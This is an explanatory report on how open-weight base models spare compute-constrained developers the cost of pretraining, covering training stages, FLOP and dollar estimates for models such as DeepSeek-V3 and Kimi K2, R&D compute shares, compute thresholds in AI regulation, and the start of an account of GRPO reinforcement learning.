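# Open base models as a pretraining subsidy for developers short of compute

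## Pretraining, post-training and open base models

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that start out random and change during training. Developers train a model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. The result is called a base model. The later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into one that answers questions, writes software or reasons through a problem at length.

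Pretraining the largest models takes more chips than most developers have. Some developers that have enough chips publish the weights of their finished models, and anyone may then download these "open-weight" models, run them and train them further. A company that starts from one does not have to do the pretraining itself and can use its own chips for the later stages of training. People disagree about how much this helps.

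### One model from raw text to product

Most developers describe their training only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, published the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The example used here is the larger of the two Olmo 3 sizes, which has 32 billion parameters.

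In pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, a penalty that is larger when the network gave the actual next token a lower probability. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. The resulting model can continue a document plausibly. When given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, since documents contain both patterns.

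The second stage continues the same kind of training on a much smaller, more carefully selected mix of data. This is generally called continued pretraining, but Ettinger and colleagues call it midtraining. Their mix combined the best of the pretraining text with maths and code problems, general-knowledge questions, instruction data and written-out reasoning. Until then the model had read at most 8,192 tokens at a time. A further stage of training on long documents raised that to about 65,000 and produced Olmo 3 Base.

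Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, here with long reasoning traces (the steps a model writes out before it answers). Next comes preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check such as a test suite marks each attempt, and the update makes attempts like those that passed more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. This stage has no example answers to copy, so the developer needs chips to generate the training data as well as to train on it.

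| Stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B | What goes in | What comes out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | A model that continues text | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Continued pretraining | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each | One model, merged from the two runs, stronger at maths and code | About 1.5 days |
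| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including long documents | The base model | About 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers with reasoning traces | A model that reasons before it answers | About 2 days |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | A better starting point for reinforcement learning | 18 hours of training, spread over several days by cluster faults |
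| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, automatic checks and the model's own rollouts | Olmo 3 Think | About 5 days |

The whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with roughly 47 days for the three base-model stages and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This figure excludes the cost of the research, in which the team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. It also excludes the reinforcement learning that the team ran after the release, for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That extra run works out to a little over a tenth of the GPU-days used in the first stage.

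A base model is very different to use from the finished product. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Olmo 3 Base scored 43.8% and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2%, though the scores come from separate test suites, so the difference is only a rough measure of what post-training did. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the same sequence of stages as Olmo 3 for a model family on AMD chips: pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

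### What a download contains

Most of a download is the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. The download normally also includes a description of the architecture (the number and width of the layers and how they connect), the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, code to run the model, and a licence.

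That is enough to use the model and train it further, and it lets an organisation avoid the "substantial costs of pretraining models from scratch" (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025, *The Use of Open Models in Research*). The organisation still needs its own hardware to run or modify the model. Miller and colleagues add that many open models lack training code and documented training data, and some lack a fully permissive licence. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" rather than "open source" for most publicly released models.

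How much is missing? Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model entries against 24 requirements for disclosing how pretraining was done. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.2 requirements on average, while the 14 entries that also came with substantial access to training code and data met 16.1. Among the open-weight entries, 23 gave the size of the training corpus and five explained adequately how the developer had acquired it. None broke the corpus down by domain to the standard required, released enough to replicate it, or gave access to the training code. Later releases often disclosed less than earlier ones, too: the score of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, held at 6 for three entries and then fell to 5, 4 and 3. (A zero in this audit means that the documents did not meet the criterion. It does not mean that they were silent, and some reports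 gave partial figures that earned no credit.)

A company that downloads a base model typically knows how much text went into it but not which text. It therefore cannot correct a fault and repeat the pretraining, or check whether the training documents included a benchmark's questions. Ettinger and colleagues consider this a real problem for research on reinforcement learning. They warn that if the publisher's midtraining data contained the test, rewards unrelated to correctness can appear to work as well as rewards for correct answers.

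Releasing everything from post-training does not make a model fully open if its base model's pretraining data and recipe are not fully available. DR Tulu is a research assistant whose makers released its weights, training data, code and search software. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) still does not count it as fully open, because it starts from an open-weight model of this kind.

Published weights also leave out the know-how gained in developing them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI developers use most of their compute for experiments. The weights result from these experiments but don't record which settings failed. Developers also have to repeat some of the experiments for each new base model. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is underdeveloped, so they have to run multiple experiments to find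 good settings for a given base model.

### Base checkpoints and post-trained releases

The label "open-weight" does not specify which of these stages the weights have gone through. A true base checkpoint is one saved before supervised fine-tuning. Many releases are post-trained models, which can answer questions without further training but which others can still train further. Some of these models have no released base. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this is true of Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that they compare with their own. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026), by contrast, publishes the base and each post-training stage in separate repositories.

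A developer who starts from a post-trained release inherits the publisher's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the pretraining. If the resulting model does well on a test, the publisher's post-training may be partly responsible, and measuring its contribution would require a comparison with the base model. The developer also inherits behaviors it may want to train away, such as a tone or a pattern of refusals.

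The line between base and post-trained checkpoints is not very sharp. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and reasoning traces in Olmo 3 Base's midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. It is still a base checkpoint by any ordinary definition, but it differs from a model trained only on web pages and books. When a publisher does not disclose the training mix, outsiders can only guess how much of this preparation a base model has had.

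### Who builds on whom

In 2023 and 2024, policymakers in Washington worried that Chinese developers would build on American weights, particularly those of Meta's Llama models. Reuters documented one case in November 2024. Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a question-answering tool for military use. Because they reused Llama's weights, they benefited from Meta's pretraining. A developer that copies only Llama's published architecture starts from random weights and must do all the pretraining itself, so it saves design work but hardly any compute. Both kinds of model are described as "based on Llama", and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) mentions them together, noting that many Chinese laboratories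 at first built on Llama "and its architecture". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes technical methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, which can help when the publisher is not open about it.

By 2026 the borrowing ran mostly the other way, with developers outside China building on Chinese base models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025 models with a Chinese base already made up 63% of new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the legal-software firm Harvey post-trained its first in-house model on the later Kimi K3, claiming state-of-the-art results on complex legal tasks (Chen, 2026, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, in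 the Chinese state-run Global Times). Other American companies use Chinese models in their operations, which may not involve much further training; Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* gives Airbnb's customer support as an example. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The pattern may not last. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

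### The subsidy and the frontier

The pretraining subsidy is the pretraining compute that a developer does not need to use because someone else has published the weights. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The publisher has already used that compute, and any number of developers can use the same weights. The subsidy excludes compute for experiments, post-training and serving customers.

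The subsidy matters most to compute-constrained developers, which have too few chips to pretrain a model at the current frontier's scale. Epoch AI calls companies with around a tenth of the frontier's compute "compute-poor". It reports that in 2025 Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lack of money can leave even an American start-up, which faces no export controls, short of compute. Chinese developers are also constrained by export controls, which have been tightening. In the week of the congressional report, the US Commerce Department announced an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from accessing AI chips remotely, according to Mint.

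The House committees name "near-frontier performance" as one reason American companies turn to Chinese models, and Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, report that experts consider the latest of these models "nearly as intelligent" as the best American ones. Such phrases mean little unless they refer to a specific test, because two models can rank differently on different tests. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a ranking of open models from 4 December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), had the highest score, 1442, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was twenty-fourth with 1368. By the usual formula for such scores, a gap of 74 points means that voters prefer GLM-4.6 about 60% of the time. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which pools ten evaluations, gpt-oss-120b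 was ahead by 59 to 56.

The date matters just as much. The release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 set off the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock-market history, at the chip maker Nvidia. In that December ranking, the model stood twenty-second among open models alone. It also helps to know who ran the test. Meinhardt and colleagues note that US government evaluators have found many leading models perform differently under independent testing than in their developers' own reports. A usable definition of near-frontier is therefore close to the best closed model available at the time, on a named test and with the gap stated.

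The strong claim about reusing open base models is that it nearly makes up for a shortage of chips, so that a compute-constrained developer with a good open base, reinforcement learning and data from the right domain can come close to the best closed models across a broad range of work. The weak claim is that reuse spares the developer only pretraining. The developer still needs rollouts, experiments and data, and a shortage of chips may limit those instead. Both claims accept that the saving is real. Choosing between them requires estimates of what share of a developer's compute would go to pretraining, how good the available bases are, and how much further training can improve them.

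## How much compute an open base model saves

The compute used to train an open base model is fairly easy to estimate. It depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses for each token and how many tokens it was trained on, and publishers often disclose both. How much of that compute a developer saves by building on the model is harder to estimate. For DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, the estimated saving ranges from about $5 million to nearly $60 million, depending on how it is counted. One way of counting gives a smaller figure as training methods improve.

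### Counting the operations

Nearly all the arithmetic in training a language model consists of multiplying numbers by the model's parameters and adding up the results. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token to make its prediction. Training then works backwards from the error to decide how to change the weights. This takes about 4N operations, because the program computes two things at every layer: how the error depends on the layer's weights, which it needs in order to update them, and how the error depends on the layer's input, which it needs in order to carry on to the layer before. The total is 6N operations per token. For D tokens of training text, the compute is

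$$C \approx 6ND$$

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their parameters form separate blocks, or "experts", and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Parameters that a token never reaches do no work on it, so N in the formula is the number of active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining. That makes

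$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

The parameter count in this formula should include only the parameters that each token passes through. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies can work out training compute under the EU's AI Act, define it as the total number of parameters. That definition is correct for the Guidelines' purposes because they offer the formula only for dense models, in which every token passes through every parameter. Using V3's total of 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, about 18 times too much.

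The formula also leaves out some compute. It omits comparing each token with the tokens before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer but is a small part of the total at the lengths most pretraining uses. It also omits generating synthetic training text, which can take substantial compute. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of fully open models whose pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters had generated all of them. Generation needs only the forward pass, so this would take 2 × 37 billion × 10 trillion, or 7.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. The largest K2-Horizon model has 23 billion active parameters, and if it was trained on 22 trillion tokens, as four models in the family were, its own pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Under these assumptions, generating the synthetic text would add about a quarter to that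 model's pretraining compute.

### Six open bases compared

The table applies the formula to six base models. Other developers have used all of them as bases except A.X K2, from the South Korean company SK Telecom, which is included because it is recent and both of its numbers are published. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters and about 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot AI published the figures for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Kimi K2. The figures for Kimi K2.5 come from *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose current text covers releases up to 2026.

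| Base model | Release | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Estimated compute (FLOPs) | Relative to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 |
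| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | about 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴, or 5.9 × 10²⁴ including Kimi K2 | 0.9 or 1.8 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 33 billion | about 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |

Kimi K2.5 has two figures because Moonshot built it by training Kimi K2 further. If the 15 trillion tokens were in addition to the 15.5 trillion used to train K2, a developer who downloads K2.5 benefits from the compute of both runs, which is the larger figure. The smaller figure counts only the compute Moonshot used for the upgrade.

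Apart from Llama, these bases took similar amounts of compute to train. Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 took nearly the same amount, although V3 has about 20 times as many parameters in total. But V3 needs far more memory to use, which matters to a developer with few chips.

The newest large base model may have taken much more compute to train than this group. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists Kimi K3, the model that Harvey post-trained, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, but gives no token count. The formula gives 6.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for each trillion tokens. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as Kimi K2, the run would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

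### From operations to chip-hours and dollars

Chip makers quote a peak speed, and real training reaches only part of it. The part it reaches is called utilisation, and the time a run needs is

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{C}{\text{peak FLOPs per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600}$$

DeepSeek reports that V3's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, which is 35% of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is higher, so its utilisation was lower than 35%. Either level is ordinary for a large training run, which suggests that DeepSeek's figures for parameters, tokens and chip-hours are consistent.

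Pretraining cost $5.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours. The base model includes that stage, so a developer who starts from it saves 2.783 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million. DeepSeek lists only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, so by its figures the base model took 99.8% of the chip time.

That percentage somewhat overstates what the base saves. In post-training, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly from the outputs of a model in its R1 series, but its cost table doesn't include training that model. (DeepSeek later gave a separate cost for R1.) The table also excludes all prior research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, as DeepSeek's report notes.

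The base could be worth more to a borrower than it cost DeepSeek to make, because the borrower might not have trained as efficiently. At 15% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would take 6.2 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour and over $18 million at $3. A team inexperienced with large runs could plausibly have utilisation that low, and it would also have to restart after faults that DeepSeek says it avoided.

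Saving $5.6 million matters more to a developer with a small compute budget. A run like V3's would cost about 4% of the $142 million that Epoch AI estimates MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first three quarters of 2025. It would take more than half the budget of a start-up with $10 million to spend on chips.

Starting from an open base model also spares a developer from having to assemble a large cluster. DeepSeek's pretraining run used 2,048 H800s for just under two months. With 256 of them, the same run would take more than 14 months even if the smaller cluster lost no efficiency, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. A developer can run experiments on small clusters whenever chips are free, but pretraining at this scale needs many chips at once for a long time. For a developer under export controls, avoiding that need may matter more than the money saved on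 renting chips.

### What counts as saved

So far, the saving has meant the compute used in the publisher's final training run, which is how the pretraining subsidy is defined. Anyone can calculate this figure once the publisher discloses the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens.

The publisher also spent compute on experiments, failed runs and synthetic data before the final run began. Adding this to the final run's compute gives a better measure of what it took to produce the base model, but publishers rarely disclose the total.

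For a developer deciding whether to download a base model, the relevant saving is the compute it would need to get an equally capable model without those weights. A skilled laboratory can use less compute than the publisher did, especially after reading the publisher's report, while a less skilled one may need more. Because methods improve, the compute needed to match any given base model tends to fall over time.

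None of these is quite the same as the cash a borrower saves, which is whatever it would otherwise have spent on pretraining. Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $61 million to pretrain at DeepSeek's efficiency and rental price. A start-up that could never have paid that much gets a model it could not otherwise have had, but it does not save $61 million by downloading it. Without the download, it may have pretrained a much smaller model or none at all.

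### The experiments behind the final run

The best evidence on programme costs is *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. It compares what three companies spent on all R&D compute with what the final runs of their released models would have cost.

The total spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents both companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and OpenAI's comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. Denain and Wu took the training compute of MiniMax's and Z.ai's models mostly from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the chip-hour formula above. They assumed a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges. Because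 a company uses the compute before it releases the model, Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Final runs in dollars | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million | $4.40 |
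| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million | $8.10 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The shares are uncertain, and most of the uncertainty about MiniMax's comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but could not remove the research for Hailuo from the total.

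The estimates also have smaller problems. Z.ai's $216 million covers only compute bought from outside suppliers, not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. For reinforcement learning, the study's main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% but its appendix gives 1% to 10%, a difference that would change the estimated cost of any run with much reinforcement learning. MiniMax's $141 million for four quarters is less than the $142 million Epoch AI gives elsewhere for the last three of them, so one of those periods is probably wrong. If the four quarters cost more than $141 million, MiniMax's share is also lower.

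Even so, only large errors would overturn the main result, which is that final runs took a minority of R&D compute both at a company spending billions and at two companies spending a few hundred million or less. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share into final runs, since they can copy what already works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

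Dividing DeepSeek's $5.6 million by these shares gives a programme cost of $25 million using MiniMax's share, $45 million using Z.ai's and $58 million using OpenAI's. These are reasonable rough guesses at what DeepSeek spent in total on the way to V3, but they overstate what a borrower saves.

The main reason is that the borrower still runs its own experiments. Like the Olmo 3 team, it has to find post-training settings that suit the base. It also has to choose and filter its own data, build tasks with automatic checks, and train versions it never releases. Dividing by the final-run share counts all this work as inherited.

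A simple expression shows how much this matters. Let F be the final-run cost and R the publisher's total R&D spending, and let s be the share of the other spending that the borrower can really skip:

$$\text{saving} = F + s\,(R - F)$$

Dividing the cost of the final run, F, by its share of the programme's compute gives the cost of the whole programme, R. Using R as the saving assumes that the borrower can skip all the other work, so that s is 1. With Z.ai's ratio and V3's cost, F is $5.6 million and R is $45 million. If the borrower can skip the final run and half of the remaining $40 million, it saves about $25 million. Skipping a quarter of the remainder instead saves about $16 million. Nobody has published a figure for s, so R is an upper limit on the saving rather than an estimate of it.

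The value of s is probably well below 1 for other reasons too. R&D spending includes basic research, products such as video models, and work on the next generation, and a borrower of one language model gets little of that. Even without the weights, a rival training from scratch could skip some experiments, because papers and rumours spread the results. Denain and Wu themselves note that a competitor who learns what works can reproduce the outcome for a fraction of the original cost. How much of the research a borrower gets also depends on the publisher. The K2-Horizon developers released data, intermediate states and the decisions behind their models along with the weights, which gives a borrower much more of the research than usual.

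Another problem is that the shares measure spending, which is not proportional to operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments, after crashes and during debugging, while final runs keep them busy. Final runs would therefore make up a larger share of R&D if it were measured in FLOPs, and the multipliers in the table would be smaller.

A developer that divides its budget as Z.ai did puts about an eighth of its R&D compute into final runs. Starting from an open base saves most of that eighth, plus whatever the developer would have spent on pretraining experiments. The developer must still supply the rest. This counts against the strong claim about open bases, because a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute also has a tenth as much for experiments, even if it downloads the weights.

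### What it would cost to match the base

One way to measure the benefit of reusing a model is to divide the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch by the compute it actually used. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) take this ratio from an earlier article by Matthew Barnett and estimate that reuse can raise it to about 10.

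Their estimate combines several kinds of experiment. Much of the evidence on distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, concerns size. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model it learned from. Orca, with 13 billion parameters, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched the performance of undistilled ones with 60% less training compute, a saving of 2.5 times. The saving was much larger for MiniMA, which its developers distilled from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using 50 times less compute.

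The rest of the evidence comes from agents trained with reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", trained agents demonstrate a task to a new one. In one experiment, the new agent needed 9.6 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. "Reincarnation" reuses earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one. It cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only by a factor of two to five when the aim was to surpass it.

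Pistillo and Villalobos say that these experiments were not designed to measure compute savings. Applying the result to open base models raises more serious problems. A student ten times smaller than its teacher needs about a tenth of the compute if both are trained on the same number of tokens, but that saves compute at equal capability only if the student is as good as the teacher, which size comparisons don't establish. The number of steps an agent takes to learn a task is a poor guide to pretraining a language model on trillions of tokens. Distillation also mostly transfers a model's behavior, whereas a developer who starts from open weights copies the model itself and continues training it.

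Another technique they give figures for, which they call model expansion, is closer to what borrowers do. A developer copies the weights of a small trained model into part of a larger network and trains the result. Across several studies, this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Most of those tests used small models such as BERT and GPT-2. A 76% saving is about a fourfold reduction in compute, well short of tenfold.

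There is also a reason not to expect a single number. Let B be the compute in the base and F now the compute the borrower adds. If every operation in the base is worth as much to the borrower as one of its own, then

$$\frac{\text{compute needed from scratch}}{\text{compute used}} = \frac{B + F}{F} = 1 + \frac{B}{F}$$

A borrower who adds 1% of the base's compute gets a ratio of 101. One who adds 11% gets 10, and one who trains for as long as the publisher did gets 2. The ratio mostly reflects how little compute the borrower has added. This fits the reincarnation result, where reusing the old agent saved much more compute in matching it than in surpassing it. The lower ratios are the relevant ones for a developer trying to reach the frontier from a base some way behind it.

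The formula also gives an upper limit because B loses value as methods improve. Someone who downloaded Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 avoided a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Five months later, DeepSeek had pretrained V3 with less than a tenth of that compute, and in DeepSeek's own tests V3's base model was stronger than any other open base available, particularly in code and mathematics. If those tests are right, the compute needed to match Llama's capability had fallen by more than 90%, at least for a developer with DeepSeek's skill. It fell less for some others, because DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments that made the run so efficient, and another laboratory would have had to learn from the published report first.

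SK Telecom reports a similar but less clear-cut improvement. It trained A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens and its successor, A.X K2, on about 8.5 trillion, including post-training. A.X K2 still scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. The company credits better data processing, but the scores are for the models after post-training, so better post-training could explain part of the gain.

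Open weights therefore lose value as they age. By the end of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B no longer saved a developer 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in any useful sense, although the formula still gives that figure. Developers who build on open base models keep benefiting only if new ones are released.

### Compute ratios in law

Lawmakers have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Both main proposals compare the compute a developer adds with the compute used to train the original.

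Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a line at 15%. They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and which describes how a model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. The error in those experiments varied by about 1% by chance, so they require a 2% improvement before concluding with 95% confidence that a model has got better. With an exponent of 0.15, the compute needed is

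$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

times the original, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. Below the line, fine-tuning would not count towards a regulatory threshold. Above it, the regulator would add the fine-tuning compute to the original total. Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near the line, since it typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute.

The derivation relies on the Chinchilla law, which applies when a developer increases both the size of the model and the amount of data, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model normally cannot change its size. In that case, an extra 14.4% of compute should reduce the general prediction error by less than 2%. The effect on a narrow task may be far larger, and a ratio of operations is a poor measure of it. Pistillo and Villalobos cite work in which further training with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved performance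 on particular tasks.

The proposed 15% line was written for Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there is currently no law the line could be added to. SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, set a fixed amount instead. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. No developer building on DeepSeek-V3 would come near those thresholds.

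The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than one-third as much compute as training the original did. A provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but a company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes and data. The Commission calls the threshold indicative and expects few modifications to reach it for now. Its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

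The duties are heavier if the original model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOPs. A company that modifies such a model by more than a third must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks. Of the six bases in the table, only Llama 3.1 405B is over 10²⁵. Kimi K3 would pass the threshold if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, close to what its predecessors were trained on. A developer that starts from existing weights has to count the compute that went into them towards this threshold, even if someone else paid for it. It can leave out compute for exploratory research that only taught its staff something. The Act's accounting is therefore close to the final-run cost and excludes most of the programme cost.

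The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But they set out how the Commission intends to enforce it. This has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's website still listed the guidelines in late August 2026, and the Commission has promised to review them when experience or technology requires it. Composer may be an early test of the one-third rule, because Cursor has said what share of the model's compute went into the base and what share into Cursor's own training.

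The two ratios can give different results for the same model. For example, a hypothetical base model called Heron has 40 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 12.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 40 billion × 12.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so the 15% threshold is 4.5 × 10²³ FLOPs and the one-third threshold is 1.0 × 10²⁴. A company continues Heron's pretraining on 1.5 trillion tokens of legal and financial text, which takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, and then spends 1.5 × 10²³ on reinforcement learning. The total is 5.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 17% of the original training compute, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

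Under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal, this is enough for the further training to count. The combined total is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still far below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the company would have had nothing to report. Under the EU guidelines, the company does not become a provider, because its further training uses well below a third of the original model's training compute. To reach a third by continued pretraining alone, it would have to train on about 4.2 trillion tokens, since compute is proportional to tokens for a model of fixed size.

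The company's total also depends on how its reinforcement learning is counted. For a base model without systemic risk, the guidelines count compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Their annex does not mention rollouts, which can account for much of the compute used in reinforcement learning. Leaving rollouts out could bring the total back under 15%.

The result also depends on what Heron's publisher discloses. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the guidelines use a fixed value instead, which for a base without systemic risk is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²². The company has used 15 times that much, so it would count as a provider even though the model and the training are the same. About 140 billion tokens of continued pretraining would have been enough to make it one. Most open-weight releases include a token count, but Islam and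 Zaman's audit found a few that did not.

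## Reinforcement learning on an open base model

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to its own V3 base. On several mathematics tests R1 matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. By DeepSeek's figures, the extra training took about a twentieth as much chip time as training the base. Within weeks other groups were running similar training on base models they had not pretrained, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen series. Their results are the most direct evidence of what a developer can do with a downloaded base and few chips, though nearly all of that evidence covers mathematics and code.

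### How GRPO works

Most of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. DeepSeek researchers introduced GRPO in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of R1 in Nature, describes the version used to train R1.

The model first writes a group of G answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ. A program then checks each answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. From the rewards it calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

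$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where rᵢ is the answer's own reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Finally the program changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. It does so by maximising

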